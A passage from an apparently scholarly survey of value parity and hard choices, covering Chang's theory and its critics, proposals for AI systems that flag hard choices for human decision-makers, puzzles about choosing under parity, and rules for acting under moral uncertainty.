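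He also doubts that Chang has shown that careers are comparable at all. Her chaining argument, which led from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, has a version about careers. If career B scores 5 for salary and 10 for working environment, and a poor career scores 1 for salary and 5 for environment, the poor career is worse in both respects, so comparing them requires no trade-off. But if we raise the poor career's salary score step by step to 10, it eventually overtakes B on salary. We then have to weigh salary against environment, and whether anyone can do that is in dispute.

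Boot argues that starting the row with a career that pays a few cents more than B does not help, because we can ignore a few cents without weighing anything. If the first career pays noticeably more than B, calling it inferior already assumes that we can weigh the two values. This is a good objection to inferring comparability from small steps, though it does not show that the careers are incomparable, which Boot says he is not trying to do.

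In 2005 Chang argued that parity has a practical role of its own in sequences of choices such as moving from banking to interior design and then back to banking without the bonus. If the options were equally good, no series of swaps could leave the person worse off. When options are on a par, she argued, a person may rationally choose either, but only given their other choices. When options are incomparable, there is no rational answer about which to choose. Boot replies that people have to avoid such losses when options are incomparable too, so the difference between parity and incomparability is only theoretical.

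A natural reply to Boot appeals to will-based reasons, though he knew of an early version of the idea and saw no difference between it and Raz's account of the will. Chang's later account differs in that a commitment changes what the person has most reason to do afterwards, whereas for Raz the will selects an option without changing the reasons. On her account, a person who has committed to philosophy has a reason to turn down a later offer from a law firm, and a person who drifted into philosophy lacks that reason.

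Parity may change how a person should live with a hard choice, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to commit to excitement or to security. Chang accepts that reasons cannot guide that step, so Boot's main point still holds. Chang's account also doesn't explain why a person could not commit to one of two incomparable careers, unless we already agree with her that such choices lie outside practical reason.

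### Machines that rank everything

Most machine learning trains a system to do well on an objective function, which scores each result with a single number. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no such function can represent options on a par, because one number must be greater than, less than or equal to another. He also criticises inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people value from what they do. If Alice becomes a lawyer, the machine may infer that she considers law at least as good as philosophy, even though she considers them on a par.

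Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that is supposed to treat men and women fairly. Its designers could require that men and women have the same chance of a positive result, or that the algorithm make errors at the same rates for both. Researchers have proved that several attractive conditions like these cannot in general all be met at once. Goodman concludes that the definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one of them. The proof is not enough to show that they are on a par, because two goals can conflict even when one matters more. He would also need to show that neither definition is better and that a small improvement to one would not make it the better one.

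In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, Chang (2025) proposes redesigning AI systems instead of keeping them away from hard choices. She thinks current designs rest on two mistakes about value. The first is using measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Amazon's recruitment software, for example, looked for people who resembled past successful hires and ended up favouring men. The second is assuming the trichotomy thesis, so the systems can only output "choose A", "choose B" or "flip a coin". She wants to add a fourth output, "hard choice".

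In her example, a machine rates a firm's job applicants on several criteria and finds two at the top, Arun and Bing. Arun is highly productive but a poor problem-solver and not much of a team player, while Bing is less productive but creative and excellent in a team. The machine classes them as on a par and passes the choice to the hiring committee. If the committee commits to productivity, it tells the machine, which gives that criterion just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead while keeping its other rankings fixed. The new weight also affects how it ranks later applicants. If the committee merely drifts towards Arun, the machine records that he got the job but continues to treat such pairs as hard.

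This adjustment may not always be possible. Suppose the committee had earlier drifted when faced with two applicants, one with Arun's scores and one with Bing's. No change of weights could put Arun ahead of Bing and leave the earlier pair on a par.

Chang insists that the machine must not simply predict what the committee would commit to. Suppose the committee only pretends to commit to productivity. The machine will then rank Charlie above Delicia because he is slightly more productive, although by the committee's real values they are on a par. It may also flag Ebo and Frances as a hard choice when the committee would consider Ebo clearly better. These errors come from a false report, and an accurate prediction would not produce them in the same way. Chang concedes in a note that a machine with perfect foresight would need to pause only so that people could actually make the commitment it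 had predicted. Her remaining objection to prediction is that people should create their own values.

In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer raised a similar question, asking whether a machine that errs only in hard cases would be so bad. Chang compared it to well-meaning parents who decide what their child should become. The child's life may be no worse, but the child has given up some agency. This seems the right way to describe the harm, since if Arun and Bing are on a par, a machine that hires Arun has not hired the worse candidate. It is harder to see why every such decision should count as misalignment, especially if the people concerned would have been happy to drift.

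A hiring committee also faces a difficulty that a single person does not. Boot accepts that individuals can express who they are through choices that reason leaves open, but notes that groups usually lack a shared will. If three members of the committee favour productivity and two favour teamwork, it is unclear what the firm has committed to. Chang, however, thinks whole societies can commit. She points to a Finnish law, discussed by Otto Sahlgren and Arto Laitinen, that lets employers choose an applicant from an underrepresented group when candidates have roughly the same qualifications. In her view, such a law may commit the country to valuing membership of such a group when candidates are on a par.

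In April 2025 the system was still being built. Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes jointly led the grant for it, which came from the UK's AI safety institute. The philosopher Kit Fine was developing the mathematics, which represents approximate differences in value between options instead of the value of each. Luigi Bonasi and Bruno Lacerda were building a version based on explicit rules, and Sian Gooding of Google DeepMind was building one based on a language model. The draft reports no test results and says there are many difficulties. Chang allows that the design could be useful even if she is wrong about parity, provided that some rankings are incomplete.

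### When nobody can step in

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) agrees that current AI agents cannot identify hard choices, but doubts that handing those choices to people is enough. Wang counts choices between incomparable options as hard, as well as choices between options on a par. An agent that pursues several goals usually combines them into one weighted score, and for any two scores, either one is higher or they are equal. The agent can instead list every option that no other option beats on all counts, but this doesn't isolate the hard choices either. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on the list because the cake is better in one respect, even though the choice between them is easy.

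This argument applies less clearly to language models. Wang accepts that a chatbot can say law and philosophy are hard to choose between, but he argues that it is playing the part of someone deciding rather than weighing goals of its own. With enough good data, a model might learn to predict which choices people find hard, but records of what people chose rarely show why. Someone who went to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking the choice over. Still, good predictions might be enough for a system that only has to flag hard choices and pass them on.

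Handing the choice to people works for hiring, where a committee has time to meet. A self-driving car may face many such choices on one journey, and giving each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. Wang sees the same problem in algorithmic trading and some military uses. Chang accepts that her design would be too slow for some purposes. She suggests that machines could skip hard cases with little effect on the outcome, but that would not help a car that faces an important hard case at speed.

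Wang suggests giving an agent several scoring models with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only when they all rank the same option higher. Suppose that law scores 9 for security and 4 for excitement, and philosophy scores 4 and 9. Law scores higher, by 7 to 6, in a model that weights security at 0.6 and excitement at 0.4, and philosophy scores higher, by 7 to 6, in one with the weights reversed. The agent therefore treats the choice as hard. If law's score for security rises to 10, law leads by 7.6 to 6 in the first model, but philosophy still leads by 7 to 6.4 in the second. The choice remains hard after a small improvement to one option, as the small-improvement argument requires.

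The idea comes from later work by Rabinowicz with Alan Hájek, and each model represents one permissible way of ranking the options. It closely resembles Elson's vague exchange rate between price and adventure, so one could build such an agent without deciding whether hard choices involve parity or vagueness, but someone would still have to decide which weights are permissible. Wang presents the proposal as a conceptual sketch and does not test it.

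Even an agent that could identify hard choices might be unable to resolve them. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, and he holds that no known technology lets an agent revise its own goals as people do. Systems that modify their own reward models still follow procedures that people designed. An agent could choose at random, which is quick and perhaps fair, but he thinks this is not always appropriate. He leaves open whether anyone should build an agent that can freely revise its own goals, because its new goals might conflict with ours.

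## Saving lives or curing a headache when moral theories disagree

A person can know exactly what each option would do and still not know which to choose, because they do not know which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do, but not how much she owes to distant strangers.

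A credence is a degree of confidence in a theory, from zero to one. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory. If choiceworthiness is measured in the same unit across theories, we can multiply an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory and add up the results to get the option's expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues hold that, by default, people should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

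In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) imagines a doctor with one vial of a drug and three patients with the same illness, a man and two chimpanzees. The doctor can cure the man, cure both chimpanzees, or split the drug, which would cure the man almost completely and the chimpanzees partly. If chimpanzees do not matter morally, curing the man scores 100, curing the chimpanzees 0, and splitting the drug 99. If they matter as much as people, the scores are 0, 200 and 199. If the doctor has 50% credence in each view, the expected scores are 50, 100 and 149, so the doctor should split the drug, although neither view ranks that option first.

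This method needs a number for every option, but no single numbers capture how options on a par compare. This is a problem even for someone who is sure about morality and unsure only about how a coin landed.

### A dollar in the right-hand box

Suppose two holidays, A and B, are on a par. One closed box holds a voucher for A and another holds a voucher for B, and a fair coin flip determined which is which. Someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. Which box should you take?

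The puzzle comes from *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010), which states it for a person who has no preference between two items and would still have none if either became slightly better. To apply it to parity, we can score the holidays in more than one way, much as Rabinowicz uses more than one permissible ranking. Suppose one scoring gives A 10 points and B 6, another gives A 6 and B 10, and the dollar is worth 1 point on both. On either scoring, the right-hand box contains 11 or 7 points, an average of 9, and the left-hand box contains 10 or 6, an average of 8. The right-hand box therefore has the higher expected value however we score the holidays.

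But if A is in the right-hand box, you are comparing A plus a dollar with B. The right-hand box scores higher on the first scoring, 11 to 6, and lower on the second, 7 to 10, so the contents are on a par. The same is true if B is on the right. You can therefore be certain, before opening either box, that the contents of the right-hand one are not better.

Hare is inclined to take the dollar. Every reason to choose the left-hand box, such as the chance of getting A, is also a reason to choose the right-hand box, and the dollar is an extra reason to choose it.

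Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* that you may take either box. Her own example is a donor who could fund 50 extra free meals a day for homeless people or an arts programme at a school in a poor area. The two are on a par, and the donor has to deliver the money in cash. The donor knows that one office is to the east and the other to the west, but cannot remember which is which. Going east would also allow the donor to give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase. Going east therefore has a higher expected value on every scoring, but Schoenfield thinks the donor may go west.

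Her argument rests on a constraint that applies when value is all that matters. You must choose an option if you are certain it will bring about more value than the other, but you are not required to choose either if you are certain that neither will bring about more. Expected value is supposed to help people get what is valuable when they lack information. She thinks a rule fails to serve that purpose if it requires you to choose the option with the higher average even when that option is certain to bring about no more value. She compares such a rule to a doctor who recommends spinach over kale when neither is healthier.

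Schoenfield also questions the appeal to reasons. If your reason for going west is to help whichever programme is there, that is not a reason to go east. She adds that people's intuitions about the case differ, and that any unease about ignoring the traveller may be a judgement about the donor's character.

She doubts that replacing parity with vagueness would solve the problem, since it would still be odd for one choice to be definitely required when neither outcome is definitely better. But this seems less odd than the original problem, because if it is indeterminate whether going east leads to a better outcome, the donor cannot be certain that it does not, and the constraint as she states it does not apply.

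### Apples, oranges and poison

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend taking the dollar. They agree that choices should serve our concern for outcomes, but they think this includes a concern for what is good about each outcome, not just for which one is better overall. In one of their examples, you choose between two job packages. The first pays $160,000 a year with 35 days' holiday. The second depends on a coin flip and pays either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. You might not prefer the first package to either possible result of the flip. But the flip averages $150,000 and 30 days, so if each extra dollar matters as much to you as the one before, and likewise each extra day, the first package has better prospects for both pay and holiday. If you ought to prefer it, Schoenfield's constraint looks wrong, because you know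 that the first package will not turn out better than what the flip would have given you.

Francis and Gustafsson also offer a more formal argument. Suppose you have no preference between an apple and an orange, but prefer both to poison in every respect. The table shows four gambles over three equally likely states of the world.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
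| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the previous one only in that the poison and one fruit have swapped places. It should not matter to you which of two equally likely states brings the poison, so you should be indifferent between neighbouring gambles, and therefore between the first and the last. Those two both give poison in state 3, and we can ignore a state in which two gambles have the same result. That leaves apple-then-orange and orange-then-apple, and you should be indifferent between these too. If we improve both fruits in one of them, you should prefer it. In the same way, you should prefer the right-hand box.

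Someone who sides with Schoenfield has to deny that indifference is transitive, deny that we may ignore shared results, or insist that it matters which state brings the poison. All three are hard to accept. This argument is about preferences and Schoenfield's is about value, but the corresponding steps seem about as plausible for value. This argument gives a better reason to take the dollar than intuitions about boxes do. However, Francis and Gustafsson do not assume that rational people can have gaps in their preferences. *Hard Choices Made Harder* concludes more broadly from puzzles of this kind that no decision theory for such cases can satisfy all of a handful of individually plausible constraints.

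### Three menus in a circle

Because of parity, a quicker argument for the right-hand box fails. The argument is that the box is better as far as money goes and not worse as far as the holiday goes, so it must be better overall. The same inference failed for the better-paid legal career.

*Parity and Pareto*, by Hedden, explains where such reasoning goes wrong. Under Strong Pareto, an option is better overall if it is better for at least one person and at least as good for everyone else. Many authors write "not worse" in place of "at least as good". The two versions are equivalent if better, worse and equal are the only relations. If there is parity, the "not worse" version is stronger, because it also covers people for whom the two options are on a par.

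Hedden rejects the stronger version because it makes betterness go in a circle. The two desserts are enough to show this, if all three diners find the sorbet on a par with the pie, with or without cream:

| Menu | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pie with cream | Sorbet | Pie |
| 2 | Pie | Pie with cream | Sorbet |
| 3 | Sorbet | Pie | Pie with cream |

Menu 1 is better than menu 2 for Ann and not worse for Ben or Cara. Menu 2 is better than menu 3 for Ben and not worse for the others. Menu 3 is better than menu 1 for Cara and not worse for the others. By the "not worse" principle, each menu is therefore better than the next, and the last is better than the first.

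Hedden concludes that several influential arguments, including some about choosing under uncertainty, fail because they rely on this principle. He thinks Broome makes the same mistake in his collapsing argument and so assumes his conclusion. The averaging argument for the right-hand box does not rely on the principle, since each scoring ranks everything and puts that box ahead. But the circle is also a problem for one defence of Schoenfield's verdict. As Francis and Gustafsson point out, if we treat a state of the world as neutral whenever neither outcome in it is better, we get the same circle, with three states in place of the three diners.

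### Gaps inside a moral theory

A moral theory can itself imply that some outcomes are on a par. Derek Parfit imagined a sequence of possible worlds that begins with many people leading excellent lives. In each later world, the lives are slightly worse but there are far more of them, and each world seems better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, a world with a vast number of lives barely worth living is better than the first. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

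In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang answers that somewhere along the row the quality of life changes enough that the next world is on a par with the one before it rather than better, which ends the chain of improvements. Parfit's own solution needs a range of worlds so good that no number of lives below that range could make a better world, which Chang thinks is too much to assume for every such row. In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, she extends the parity answer to similar puzzles, such as one that leads from a lifetime of minor pains to a year of torture. Breaking the chain blocks Parfit's argument, but it does not show that the last world is worse than the first.

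Someone may have some credence in a theory with gaps like these and some in a theory without them. MacAskill and colleagues suggest a rule for such cases, although they describe the gaps as incomparability rather than parity. Their rule uses completions of a theory, each of which keeps all the comparisons the theory already makes and fills in the rest, so that every option has a score. One option is more appropriate than another, meaning that a rational and conscientious person would prefer it, if its expected choiceworthiness is higher on every completion of every theory the person has credence in.

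Suppose Schoenfield's donor has 60% credence in a theory that puts the meals 5 points ahead of the arts programme, and 40% in a theory that leaves the two on a par, with completions that range from 4 points in favour of the meals to 4 points against. Weighted by credence, the first theory gives the meals a lead of 3 points, and the second counts against them by at most 1.6, so the meals are more appropriate on every completion. If the first theory favoured the meals by only 2 points, they would lead on some completions and trail on others, and neither option would be more appropriate. MacAskill and colleagues can accept some results like this, because they expect that one option will usually be more appropriate.

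The rule has the same form as the averaging that Schoenfield rejects. If a person had only one theory, and the two holidays were on a par under it, then under the rule they should take Hare's right-hand box. Anyone who accepts Schoenfield's constraint therefore needs a different rule for moral uncertainty too.

### A headache worth a trillion points

The rule has trouble when a theory has very large gaps. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 99.99% credence in utilitarianism, here the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible. Their other 0.01% is in a view that never weighs one person's welfare against another's, like the Pareto rule that limited Chang's chaining argument. The person can save a hundred lives, prevent somebody else's headache or do nothing.

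Utilitarianism scores the options at 1,000,000, 1 and 0. On the other view, saving the lives and preventing the headache are both better than doing nothing, but they are incomparable with each other. A completion of that view can therefore give them any positive scores, including these:

| Option | Utilitarianism (99.99%) | A completion of the other view (0.01%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
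| Save a hundred lives | 1,000,000 | 1 | About 999,900 |
| Prevent a headache | 1 | 1,000,000,000,000 | About 100,000,000 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On this completion, preventing the headache wins by about a hundred to one. Saving the lives wins on others, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. Most important moral choices involve trade-offs between people or values, so a tiny credence in a view like this would leave nearly all of them undecided. MacAskill called this problem infectious incomparability, in work that goes back to his 2013 article *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*.

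The trillion matters only if a point on one theory is worth the same as a point on the other, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to assume this. They question why a theory that contains so much incomparability should be treated as comparable with other theories. They would instead rescale the two sets of scores to have the same variance, which measures how widely scores spread around their average.

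Dividing the utilitarian scores by a million gives 1, 0.000001 and 0, and dividing the scores from the hostile completion by a trillion gives almost 0, 1 and 0. Each set now has one option at 1 and two at or near 0, so both variances are about 2/9. Saving the lives has an expected score of about 0.9999, against about 0.0001 for curing the headache. No other completion is more hostile to saving the lives, so saving them has the highest expected score on every completion.

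After rescaling, a theory's influence depends on how much credence the person has in it, not on how large its numbers are. If the person had more than 50% credence in the second view, the hostile completion would again favour curing the headache, and the rule would give no verdict. That seems tolerable for someone who mostly believes that welfare cannot be compared between people.

A more serious worry is that variance depends on which options we count. Suppose we add a fourth option, saving ten million other people, which scores 100 billion on utilitarianism. If we rescale the utilitarian scores so that this option scores 1, saving the hundred scores only 0.00001. On a completion that puts curing the headache at 1 and everything else close to 0, curing the headache then beats saving the hundred by about ten to one. This doesn't matter if the person can save the ten million, because that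 option beats both. But if options that nobody can take also count towards the variance, the original problem could return.

Christian Tarsney raised a different objection, which MacAskill and colleagues report. Suppose that one theory values only pleasure, while another values both pleasure and beauty and treats them as absolutely incomparable. The theories seem to agree about pleasure, so it looks wrong to treat them as having no common measure. MacAskill and colleagues are not fully convinced that it is wrong, but they offer a second method that lets the theories agree about pleasure. It equalises the variances of pleasure and beauty within the second theory, only for the purpose of making decisions. This meets the objection, but it gives pleasure and beauty an exchange rate that they lack under the second theory, so even a person certain of that theory would no longer face hard choices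 between them.

### Comparing one theory with another

Two moral theories can each rank every option and still have no common unit. In 2018, Tarsney proposed basing comparisons between theories on what he calls intertheoretic agreement. If two theories agree about part of morality, as the two theories about pleasure seem to, that part can serve as a common measure. His approach doesn't provide a common measure for theories that have no such agreement.

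In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) gives an example in which this approach does not help. Extani does not know whether eating fish is permissible, because he cannot decide between the theories of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. Even if each philosopher had given Extani precise scores for his options, he would have no reason to think the two used the same unit.

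Another character, Inti, is unsure how much animal suffering matters because her own intuitions conflict. She scores her options in a unit she sets herself. If animal suffering hardly matters, eating the fish scores 1 and avoiding it scores −1. If it matters as much as human suffering, eating the fish scores −6 and avoiding it still scores −1, because missing lunch frustrates her just as much. With equal credence in each view, eating averages −2.5 and avoiding averages −1, so she should avoid the fish. Aboodi argues that her comparison can be justified because she used the same unit for both sets of scores. Jennifer Carr had proposed avoiding the problem by dividing credence among possible scorings instead of theories, but Aboodi replies that the scorings still need a common unit.

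MacAskill and colleagues are more optimistic. They hold that choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass, so two theories can rank all options the same way but differ in how much choiceworthiness they assign. Someone who thinks relatives matter more than strangers might come to suspect that everyone matters equally. Equality could raise strangers to the level of relatives or lower relatives to the level of strangers. Suppose relatives originally count for 10 and strangers for 1, and the person has 50% credence in equality. If equality means 10 for everyone, saving two strangers has an expected choiceworthiness of 11, compared with 10 for saving one relative. If it means 1 for everyone, saving the relative is better, at 5.5 compared with 2. MacAskill and colleagues think the person's reasons for believing in equality can help show which version to take seriously.

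A rough comparison is often enough to settle a choice. Suppose that Inti had borrowed the second set of scores from someone, and knew only that one borrowed point was worth between 0.5 and 2 of hers. Eating the fish scores 2 points higher on the first set, and avoiding it scores 5 points higher on the second. If she gives both sets equal credence, she should avoid the fish as long as a borrowed point is worth more than 0.4 of hers. That is true across the whole range, so she doesn't need to know the exact rate. If the rate could be anything, neither option would be better at every rate.

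### Whether it matters that a gap is parity

The completion rule would give the same result if the 0.01% view held that saving the lives and preventing the headache were on a par instead of incomparable. A completion has to preserve only the theory's judgements that one option is at least as choiceworthy as another. The theory makes no such judgement about options that are on a par or incomparable, so a completion can score either one higher.

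Calling the gaps parity rather than incomparability could still affect the choice of rescaling. MacAskill and colleagues justify equal variances by the amount of incomparability in the theory. That reason is weaker if the gaps are cases of parity, because options on a par are comparable. Without the rescaling, the problem of the trillion-point headache would return.

On Chang's account, options on a par are supposed to be roughly close in value, but a completion that scores one at a trillion and the other at 1 does not keep them close. If completions had to preserve rough closeness as well as order, a theory with parity would allow far fewer of them than a theory with incomparability, so a small credence in the theory with parity would leave fewer choices undecided. MacAskill and colleagues' definition has no such condition, and adding one would be hard without a way to measure how close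 two options on a par must be.
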